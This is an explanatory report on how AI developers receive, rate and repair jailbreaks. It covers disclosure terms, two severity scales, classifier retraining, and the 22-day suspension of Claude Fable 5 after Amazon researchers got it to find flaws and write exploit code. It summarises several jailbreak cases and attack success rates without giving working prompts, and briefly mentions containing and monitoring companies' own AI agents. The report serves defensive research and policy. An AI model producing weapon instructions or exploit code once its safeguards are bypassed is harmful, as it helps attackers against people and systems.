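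Google justifies its policy by saying that a disclosure programme does not suit jailbreaks, because fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Both claims could be true, since a developer can quickly block one technique without fixing the weakness that allows new ones. But a developer has to know about a technique to block it, and Google's feedback buttons have no place to describe the method.

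A company that provides an email address for reports may still not answer them. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, with partly blacked-out evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

### Secrecy and self-grading

Companies have good reason for some secrecy, because criminals could immediately use a working jailbreak published before the developer can block it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but object that the confidentiality agreements have no end date. In its weapons-related programme, Anthropic forbids participants to disclose even jailbreaks it has already fixed without its consent. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. In conventional cybersecurity, researchers usually give the developer a few months to fix a flaw, then publish.

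The agreements also make it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company when the same jailbreak works on its model, so the first company may be the only one that knows. Researchers who refuse to sign have no safe alternative, and some post their jailbreaks on social media. Critics of OpenAI's bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 made similar complaints on the forum Hacker News, where one user said signing such an agreement was "a lot to ask".

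Barton-Cooper and Gleave's other main complaint is that companies grade reports about their own models, usually by rules outsiders cannot see. A company that advertises its safeguards has a reason to call a jailbreak minor. Gleave says developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are and decide alone when to act.

The dispute over Fable 5 shows both the problem and a partial remedy. A few days after the model's release, the US government acted on a suspected jailbreak, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. After reviewing the written report with the government and Amazon, Anthropic concluded that older models could find the same software flaws. That conclusion suited the company. But it named the models it had compared, including some made by its competitors, so outsiders could repeat much of the comparison. (The next section covers the suspension and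 the severity scale that came out of it.)

Companies may also have a legal reason to avoid reports, because a record of a known danger could help people who later sue them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave raise this possibility but have no direct evidence that any company ignored a report for this reason. An understaffed safety team would also leave reports unanswered. Both men would gain from better-paid and more open programmes, but that does not weaken their main evidence, the wording of the companies' terms.

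### One report for everyone affected

A researcher who wants to report a jailbreak may have to submit it separately to a dozen organisations. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) called for shared reporting infrastructure and better protection for independent researchers. Longpre and colleagues then surveyed 12 reporting systems. Only three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms ranged from seven to 53 questions.

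FLARE-AI is an open-source tool for reporting any kind of AI flaw or incident. Its designers consulted 49 experts, who disagreed about how much to ask. Researchers wanted a short form, while companies wanted the exact model, its version, and how and where the person accessed it. FLARE-AI requires six answers and shows further questions only if they apply, up to 30 in total. It then produces a standard report and suggests which developers and public bodies should get it. It directs anyone reporting child sexual abuse material to the proper authorities, because forwarding the material could be illegal.

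When FLARE-AI launched on July 1, 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). Researchers could still download a report and send it themselves. One direct route goes to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988. The university says its experts review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the companies affected.

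Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would vet the people who submit them, grade each jailbreak by a common standard, and tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would have a limited period to make repairs, after which researchers could publish and collect a reward funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks it had received and how long each company took to fix them. Until it exists, Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask companies to publish their grading rules, accept reports all year, and let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a repair.

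The fix-time figures might be the most useful part, because buyers and regulators have little independent evidence of how quickly each developer responds. But a collection of working jailbreaks would be an attractive target for thieves, and a body that depends on developers for money might hesitate to embarrass them. The number of reports could also be a problem. At a July 2026 forum held by the CVE Program (2026), which assigns reference numbers to known software flaws, participants said AI was already increasing the number of reports and the work of checking them. A clearinghouse open to everyone would need enough experts to find the few dangerous jailbreaks among many trivial ones before its repair deadline passed.

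## Rating a breach, repairing it or withdrawing the system

A developer that accepts reports from anyone will receive more jailbreaks than it can repair at once, so it has to judge which ones are dangerous. Since 2005, software companies have had a common system for rating the severity of flaws in their products from 0 to 10, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In June 2026 Anthropic complained that AI developers had no equivalent for jailbreaks, and that governments therefore had no agreed standard for when to act. The US government had just made Anthropic withdraw its newest models over a jailbreak that the company considered minor.

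### Two severity scales

At the start of July, Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which covers jailbreaks that help with hacking. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, presented it as a way for companies and governments to discuss the risks. A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
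- Breadth is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort someone who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The grader first scores capability gain from 0 to 4. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, it scores 0 and the grading ends there, with a rating of CJS-0 (informational). Otherwise the grader adds up the four scores and converts the total to low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4).

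A breach can rate high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization, or the reverse, because the two ratings concern different skills. A simple prompt that gets a model to explain a well-known scanning tool is easy to use but adds almost nothing to an attacker's abilities. A technique that takes an expert prompter weeks to apply could produce attack code that saves a professional hacker months of work. Capability gain is lower if many of the model's outputs are wrong, because the attacker then needs the expertise to pick out the good ones.

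The calculated level is a floor, so the grader can raise it but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- A single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no quick way to block the technique.
- The jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with another one that is still open.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If each step were fivefold, one critical jailbreak would matter as much as 125 low ones. A company that repaired 100 low-level jailbreaks before a critical one would have worked in the wrong order.

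Adding the scores can hide a serious jailbreak, however. One that scores 1 on every axis gets the same total as one that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the others, although a small gain is much less worrying than expert-level help. Graders can correct this by raising the level, but that depends on their judgement, and they may work for the company whose safeguard failed.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own scale for rating jailbreaks, with comments open until December 21. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes four components, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Capability gain also sets a ceiling and a floor for the rating, so a jailbreak that adds little capability cannot rank as serious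 even if everybody can use it, and one that adds a great deal cannot rank as trivial even if it is hard to find.

The scales are probably related. Anthropic drafted its version with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all belong to the Forum, as Anthropic does.

### Scoring Log4Shell

Anthropic illustrates its scale with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. The flaw was in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs use to record events, and it let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, and the same jailbreak today, when every security scanner detects the flaw.

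The table shows illustrative scores for a version of this example under both scales. In this version, the jailbreak works only on Log4Shell, a skilled prompter needs many attempts, and the person who found it has told only the developer. The scores do not come from Anthropic or the Forum.

| | Anthropic's draft, 2021 | Anthropic's draft, today | Forum's version 1.0, 2021 | Forum's version 1.0, today |
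|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 out of 4 | 0 | 3 out of 3 | 0 |
| Breadth or scope | 0 | not scored | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of use | low | not scored | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of finding the technique | 0 | not scored | 0 | 0 |
| Result | Level based on the total, with good reason to raise it | CJS-0 | High gain stops the rating from falling far | Zero gain holds the rating down |

In 2021, nearly all the points under Anthropic's draft would have come from capability gain, because a technique that works on a single flaw scores 0 for breadth. That total would have understated the danger of a flaw that threatened servers worldwide. But Anthropic's first reason for raising the level is a critical flaw in widely used software, so a sensible grader would have raised it.

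The score for scope is debatable under the Forum's scale. Kumari's *Explained* describes scope as how broad or powerful the newly available capability is. Finding one flaw is narrow, but control of somebody else's server is powerful, so a grader who gave more weight to power might score it 3 instead of 1. Companies that want comparable ratings will need worked examples to settle such choices.

The model does the same thing in 2021 and today, but the rating falls because other tools have caught up. This makes sense for deciding what to repair first. It also means that a rival could lower the rating of a jailbreak in a developer's model by releasing an equally capable model with no safeguards, even though that would help attackers. Comparing each jailbreak with the tools available on a fixed earlier date as well would reveal this drift, as it does for new models.

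### What a rating leaves out

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in CVSS, which scores the severity of software flaws, and in two later systems, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and SSVC helps an organisation decide how quickly to act. The security industry needed both because attackers never exploit most published flaws, and a severity score cannot identify the ones they will exploit.

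Neither jailbreak scale has a separate score for whether attackers are already using a technique. The ease scores only suggest how likely that is. Yet Anthropic's example of the most severe kind of jailbreak is one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. Developers can find some evidence of such use by searching their stored conversations.

Ratings can also go out of date quickly. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores 0 for discoverability, but it would get the full score once someone posted it online. Developers therefore have to re-rate an unresolved jailbreak whenever its circumstances change.

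Deployers need their own rating because the damage depends on what the model can reach. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that organisations should judge an incident by its consequences, such as access to private data, and not only by the technique. The same jailbreak might produce an embarrassing reply from an airline's chatbot and expose customer records through another company's assistant.

Both scales cover only hacking. Anthropic excludes scams, cryptocurrency theft and automated purchasing from the scope of its hacking classifiers, so a jailbreak used for fraud would need a different scale, as would one that produced instructions for a biological weapon.

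### Choosing a response

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out what a developer can do after discovering that a released model is dangerous. The developer can restrict particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove features, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. The paper borrows its method from cybersecurity, where companies prepare for incidents, watch for them, respond to them, and then review what happened.

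Banning accounts is quick and affects few people, but the jailbreak keeps working for everybody else. Bans work best when only a handful of users know the technique. Investigators may want to delay a ban for a day to find connected accounts, which is reasonable for a spammer but much harder to justify for someone halfway through a break-in.

Narrowing access affects more people. A developer can turn off a feature such as running code, send risky requests to a weaker model, or limit the strongest model to customers whose identity it has checked. Suspending the model stops both misuse and legitimate use of the hosted service.

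Suppose a jailbreak will take ten days to fix. While the model stays fully available, attackers do $200,000 of damage a day. Suspending it costs honest customers $1 million a day. Turning off one feature costs them $100,000 a day and prevents 90% of the damage. If the jailbreak spreads, the damage rises to $2 million a day.

| Response | Ten-day cost, jailbreak known to a few | Ten-day cost, jailbreak widely known |
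|---|---|---|
| Leave the model as it is | $2 million | $20 million |
| Turn off one feature | $1.2 million | $3 million |
| Suspend the model | $10 million | $10 million |

Turning off the feature is cheapest in both cases. Suspension is best only if the jailbreak is widely known and the developer cannot narrow access. This calculation would be misleading for a jailbreak that might help someone kill thousands of people, because average daily damage could be zero until the day of the attack.

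Developers can prepare narrower options in advance. O'Brien, Ee and Williams recommend that developers keep control over access, maintain a team to make these decisions, and make clear to business customers that such restrictions may happen. A hospital that knows its supplier might withdraw a model at short notice can arrange a substitute beforehand.

### Repairing a classifier from a few examples

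Limiting access allows time for a repair. The quickest lasting repair is usually to retrain a classifier, which takes far less work than retraining the main model. Blocking only the exact prompt that was reported would achieve little, because the attacker could reword it.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing only a few. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, had an AI model write many variations on each observed jailbreak, then compared five ways of using them to update a defence. The best method was to fine-tune a classifier that screens users' requests, using the variations as training data.

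With one example from each family of attacks, this repair cut the success rate more than 240-fold on attacks of the same kinds and more than 15-fold on less familiar ones. If an attack had worked 48% of the time, a 240-fold cut would leave 0.2% and a 15-fold cut 3.2%. At 3.2% per try, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about 22 independent tries.

The developer cannot use the method until it has seen an example, and the method does not undo earlier harm. Like Singh's monitor, it therefore suits small, repeated losses better than a single disaster. The test also used attacks from known families. This is a reason for caution, because in retests by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attacks beat defences trained on known attacks at least 96% of the time.

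*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a related approach on ten months of real conversations. A detector trained once got worse as users invented new jailbreaks. Retraining it every week on its own labels, with no new human labels, reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

A detector that learns from its own labels can easily keep missing an attack it has never recognised. Piet and colleagues therefore added a second check that tested whether a suspicious prompt made a model answer requests already known to be harmful. This check missed 4.1% of jailbreaks but caught some new ones that the retrained detector had missed.

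Repairs also have to carry over to the next model. FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers got past the newer model's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including chemical weapons and hacking. Developers could avoid this by running every jailbreak they know of against each new model before release.

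### Copies that nobody can repair

O'Brien, Ee and Williams exclude openly released models from their advice because a developer has almost no way to enforce restrictions on them. A developer can publish a repaired version of an open-weight model, but most of the people who want it are honest users, and an attacker who has a working copy will keep it.

The developer can still warn users and make sure the next model does not have the same weakness. Companies that run the model for customers can add their own classifiers. Defenders can still use a severity rating to judge which attacks to expect and which software to repair first.

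### Sharing warnings and rehearsing

Many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, so a developer that fixes one without telling its rivals may leave them exposed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists a "first-of-its-kind" information-sharing agreement, dated March 2025, and a brief on sharing information and responding to incidents, dated May 2026. Companies may still hesitate to share, because a warning helps competitors and shows more people how the attack works. A description of the type of attack, with a few examples, may be enough for another company to train its own classifier.

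After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for independent testing. It also agreed to take part in a government clearinghouse for software flaws established by a June 2 executive order. For the most severe jailbreaks, it would begin temporary measures as soon as it confirmed the severity, and a team would watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

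FAR.AI wants companies to share defences as well as warnings. Alongside its July ranking, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that leading developers already use. That makes it hard for a company to object that the measures are impractical, although a small developer might still find them expensive.

Rehearsals test a response plan before anybody needs it. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran a four-hour exercise on an attack involving an AI system, with more than 50 experts from government and industry. An exercise like this can reveal that two teams each expect the other to make a decision, or that nobody has a phone number for the cloud company that resells the model.

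A developer could rehearse its response to a serious breach in the same way. The organisers might announce that a universal jailbreak has appeared on a forum, then measure how long staff take to confirm it, turn off the affected feature and tell business customers. They could also have staff cut off one group of users while keeping the service running for the rest. Anthropic received a nearly identical order in June 2026 and could not carry it out.

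### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and initially went only to a small number of vetted organisations. Fable 5 went to the public with what Anthropic called its strongest safeguards yet. Those safeguards were the main thing stopping the public from using the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, which Anthropic said exceeded that of all but the most skilled experts. A breach could therefore matter more than the same breach in a weaker model.

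Before release, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, none of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also said perfect resistance was probably impossible. It aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to detect successful ones quickly.

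Researchers at Amazon got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and on Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an export-control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States.

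The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It kept its other models running.

The government restored access in stages, approving Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifting the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, 22 days after its release. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, which fits a concern about who could use the technology better than a concern about the jailbreak alone.

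In the meantime, Anthropic trained a classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report and said it blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. If 1% of tries got through, an attacker with 100 tries would probably succeed at least once. Anthropic says the answers that get through may contain some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The repair took at most 18 days, within the month that Clymer and colleagues allow in their example. However, the model was unavailable throughout, so the episode does not show how much harm a jailbreak could do while customers still had access.

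### How the safety margin works

Before the suspension, users had complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad. The breadth was partly deliberate, because Anthropic had widened Fable's safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for how harmful it looks, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. Out of 10,000 requests, 100 are harmful.

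| Blocking starts at | Requests blocked | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| 50 | 300 | 95 | 205 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 99 | 901 |

Lowering the starting point from 80 to 50 catches 20 more harmful requests and blocks 180 more harmless ones, or 9 for each harmful request caught. Lowering it again to 20 catches only 4 more and blocks another 696, or 174 for each. Widening a margin that is worthwhile at first can therefore block far more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it catches.

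The margin also absorbs some jailbreaks. Suppose a trick makes every request look 25 points safer, so a harmful request that would have scored 90 now scores 65. It gets through if blocking starts at 80 but not if it starts at 50. With blocking at 50, the trick mainly lets through requests that would have scored between 50 and 75, and most of those are harmless. Anthropic calls such a jailbreak minor because it unblocks requests in the margin but not the harmful ones beyond it. A universal jailbreak would make even the worst requests look safe.

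A further difficulty with Fable is that Anthropic wants to let it find flaws that other models can find and stop it from finding those that only Fable can, but the two kinds of request can look identical. A programmer who asks for a code review does not know in advance whether her code contains a simple mistake or a flaw as serious as Log4Shell, and a classifier that reads only her request cannot distinguish the two cases either. A classifier that reads the answer might do better, but it would have to judge how hard the flaw was to find.

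Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not give the size of the increase in its announcement. If the classifier screened a million routine coding requests a day, an increase of 0.1 percentage points would block 1,000 more requests a day and send them to the weaker Opus 4.8.

### What remains in dispute

The largest disagreement is about whether Amazon's finding was dangerous. Anthropic said the technique essentially amounted to asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws, which security staff do every day. It reported that older models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one of them. On Anthropic's own scale, the capability gain would therefore be zero and the jailbreak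 would be rated CJS-0.

The comparison shows that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find, but the government may have been asking a broader question. The same technique might uncover harder flaws in other code. Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set its strongest model apart. To test that claim, outsiders would need to run the technique on code with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic also published the scale after the dispute, so its rating of zero is not an independent verdict.

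Anthropic's description of the evidence also changed. On June 12 it mentioned only a demonstration that identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On June 30 it added that Fable had written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's draft rules classify exploit development as high-risk work that Fable should refuse for now, so at least that part of the breach seems to go beyond the safety margin. Defenders write such code to prove that a flaw is real, which may be why Anthropic still described the work as routine.

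The government's reasons are harder to assess. According to Anthropic, the letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. Officials may have had information they did not share, or they may have acted quickly on an incomplete report, as Anthropic implied when it called the order a misunderstanding. The government lifted the controls only after Anthropic had added a classifier and promised closer cooperation, so the decision to lift them does not show which explanation is right.

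Anthropic says that CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This supports the company's general claim, but it is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and strong safeguards can still have a specific gap. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable, which also supports Anthropic's claim. However, FAR.AI used fixed attacks and ran its tests in July, when the new classifier may already have been in place, so its result is weak evidence about the version that Amazon tested.

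Amazon's position is ambiguous. Its researchers wrote the report, and it then helped review the evidence and draft the severity scale. It has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells Claude through its cloud service, so it stood to lose from a suspension. Reporting the weakness does not imply that Amazon wanted the model withdrawn, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it asked for that.

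Critics of the safeguards can cite 0DIN's claim that it already held 11 jailbreaks for Fable. If so, the government reacted to one jailbreak among many and might have picked the wrong one. The number alone does not show that the safeguards were dangerously weak, because all 11 could have been minor. An independent grader, such as the clearinghouse that Gleave and Barton-Cooper want, could settle the question by scoring all the jailbreaks on the same scale.

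There is also disagreement about whether withdrawal was proportionate. Anthropic argued that if every model were recalled over one narrow jailbreak, all leading developers would essentially have to stop releasing new models, because everybody's safeguards have such weaknesses. The government could reply that the rule need apply only to models with unusually dangerous abilities, which are the reason Anthropic gave Fable stronger safeguards. But an export control is a poor tool for this because it sorts users by nationality, and an American criminal could use the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one.

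Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the law requires a transparent process based on technical evidence. A workable process would probably need a severity scale, a grader who does not work for the developer, and a deadline for repairs before any withdrawal. It would also need an exception for emergencies, when waiting for a full assessment could do more harm than a mistaken suspension.

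Customers outside the United States learned that they could lose access to a leading American model within hours. Resilient Cyber says the episode prompted wider discussion of open-source models and AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to run AI without depending on another government. A foreign company could avoid being cut off by another order if it moved to an open-weight model, but the model's developer could not recall the weights if somebody found a serious jailbreak.

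## How much effort the work gets, and what the law requires

Anthropic repaired the gap behind Fable 5's suspension within 18 days, but its announcement did not mention how many people that took. Companies commonly publish success rates for their safeguards and accounts of the attackers they caught, but very little about staff or spending. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Major gaps in disclosure included computing resources and effects after release.

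### Staff

Anthropic has published the most about staffing. In June 2026 it said that, in the month before launch, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards by transferring people from other teams. It gave no starting figure, so we don't know how many people it added.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide push that began in early April, two months before Fable 5 came out, because the security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. About 150 product engineers switched to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it returned to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

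Most of the results Anthropic lists protect its own systems. For example, fewer accounts have standing access to model weights or customer data, and its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. These measures help against thieves, such as the criminal who tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model. They also help contain Anthropic's own AI agents, which was one of their purposes. They do little against a customer who jailbreaks Fable 5, so the figure of 150 engineers doesn't measure how many people work on misuse. The two statements may also overlap, since researchers who moved to safeguards in spring could be among those who doubled the Fable team.

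Borrowing staff is quick, and a company that halts new features to do it is making a real sacrifice. But permanent posts matter more, because attackers keep trying after the borrowed engineers go back. The round-the-clock team that Anthropic promised for jailbreak reports will need at least five full-time employees to keep even one person on duty, since a week has 168 hours and staff take leave and get sick.

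OpenAI and Google have published no comparable figures. The best attempt to get them is a survey in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked on their safety research teams. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers, and no figure appears for Google DeepMind. Only Z.ai (Zhipu) gave a number, reporting "10+" people on a team that works on jailbreak prevention, classifiers and similar product safety.

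Even full answers to the survey would not have shown how many people work on countering misuse, because its definition of safety research includes work on understanding models' internals and on whether models behave as intended. A company could employ hundreds of such researchers and only a handful of people who investigate fraudulent accounts. Other announcements can cause the same confusion. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring tools should alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of concerning activity, but this refers to activity by OpenAI's own models, not its users.

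Most of the money OpenAI has announced is for work outside the company. In its survey answer, OpenAI says that its nonprofit arm, the OpenAI Foundation, will invest at least $1 billion within a year. One core focus is resilience to AI, which includes independent testing and industry standards. The answer does not include what OpenAI spends on reviewing alarms or repairing classifiers for ChatGPT.

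### The computing cost of classifiers

Only computing cost has good published figures, although they all come from Anthropic. In the 2025 *Constitutional Classifiers* paper, using classifiers to screen requests added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, uses far less computing power. The table compares four designs, with the previous system's computing power set to 100. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

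| Design | Computing cost | Ordinary requests refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier that reads the request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| A small classifier that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

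The third design saved money because only about 10% of traffic reached the larger classifier, but the small classifier still read all of it and accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost. The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes as it writes. The probe costs almost nothing and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines both scores to judge those cases.

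If the previous system added 23.7% to the model's running cost, as in the 2025 paper, the final one adds about 0.8% (3.5% of 23.7%). The company with the $100 million bill would pay roughly $800,000 for it. These classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so screening for hacking or fraud would cost extra.

The design that uses the least computing needs an eighth as much as the third design, but it refuses about 1,400 more requests in every ten million. Its lead in security rests on very little evidence. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, against two in 226,000 for the second design, and that difference could easily be luck.

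Computing cost is therefore a weak excuse for a large developer to leave out these classifiers. Many deployers cannot use a probe, because it needs access to the model's internal signals, which a company using someone else's hosted model normally lacks. Such a company has to pay for a separate classifier or rely on the developer's.

Human testing was also fairly cheap. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 1,736 hours that people spent attacking the final system would have cost about $174,000. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) lists internal teams, outside red teams, researcher access programmes and bug bounties among the ways developers test safeguards. It gives no costs, noting only that the time and resources needed vary significantly.

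### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies' safety practices twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Overall scores run from 0 to 4.3, like American university grade point averages.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms |
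|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Only a minority of the indicators directly concern opponents. These indicators include bug bounties, outside testing before release, and whether a company protects its safeguards from removal by further training. Others cover topics such as military use and whistleblowing. One indicator is whether the company endorsed a 2025 public statement on superintelligence that the Institute organised, so a company's grade depends partly on whether it agrees with the graders' sponsor.

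The four companies in FAR.AI's July test nevertheless come in the same order in the Future of Life Institute's overall scores, with xAI (by then SpaceXAI) last. Agreement over four companies is weak evidence, but a mismatch would have been more worrying.

The index stopped collecting evidence on June 3, six days before Anthropic released Fable 5, so the grades do not reflect how Anthropic handled that summer's jailbreak. The grades also reward disclosure. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey and took the top five places. A company that works hard but publishes nothing would probably get a low grade.

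### What researchers study

Published research shows a similar imbalance. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies and six American universities. They classified 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research, then searched titles and abstracts for terms connected with high-risk uses of released systems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

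About 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' matched, which came to 67 and 217 papers after dividing the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Only four papers in the whole collection addressed moderation and filtering. Companies contributed eight papers to the category closest to criminal misuse, which combined misinformation with spam and phishing.

About 16% of the companies' generative AI papers concerned safety or reliability, compared with 12% of the universities', but most of that work dealt with training and testing a model before release. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company that studies harm from its own product creates evidence for people who might sue it. They also blame a research culture that focuses on dangers from the model itself.

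The count probably understates the work on opponents. It would miss a paper about jailbreaks that used none of the search terms, and companies do not publish everything their fraud investigators learn. The data also stop in March 2025, before much of the research on classifiers, safety cases and adaptive testing. Strauss and colleagues want outside researchers to have access to companies' usage records, so a large gap supports their case. Even so, four papers on filtering is very few for the safeguard hosted models depend on most.

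### What deployers do

Deployers disclose even less than developers, and most evidence about them comes from surveys. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook*, a yearly survey of executives and security specialists, 37% of respondents in the 2025 edition had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, rising to 64% in the 2026 edition. Such a process can be anything from an adaptive test to a form that the supplier fills in. The question also covers only checks before deployment, so it does not show how many companies look for attacks afterwards.

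A rough budget shows what a more serious effort might cost. All the figures here are assumptions. Suppose a travel company with 800 employees runs a customer-service chatbot on another company's model. The chatbot handles a million conversations a year, and one in ten involves a refund that the chatbot can approve by itself. One conversation in 5,000 is an attempt at fraud. The company's detector catches 90% of these attempts and wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate conversations. Outside testers charge $250 an hour, security staff cost $60 an hour, and a human chat agent costs $240 a day and handles 40 conversations in that time.

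| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| One full adaptive test | 80 hours at $250 | $20,000 |
| Three shorter tests after changes | 3 × 24 hours at $250 | $18,000 |
| Fixing what the tests find | 150 hours at $60 | $9,000 |
| Reviewing alarms | 5,179 alarms, 10 minutes each, at $60 an hour | $52,000 |
| Someone on call for emergencies | 52 weeks at $500 | $26,000 |
| Reserve agents for ten days without automatic refunds | 7 agents × 10 days at $240 | $17,000 |
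| Training the reserve agents | 7 agents × 2 days at $240 | $3,000 |
| Total | | $145,000 |

This comes to about 15 cents a conversation, compared with $6 for a conversation with a human agent. The largest item, reviewing alarms, depends almost entirely on the detector's false positive rate. It would cost about $12,000 at a rate of 0.1% and about $200,000 at 2%. A company that buys a cheap detector may therefore spend several times its price on staff time to review alarms.

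The reserve covers the loss of only one function. If the whole chatbot went down, the company would need 69 agents, who would cost about $166,000 for ten days and be almost impossible to find overnight. A tested connection to a second supplier's model would be more realistic. Ten days may also be too short, since Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three weeks.

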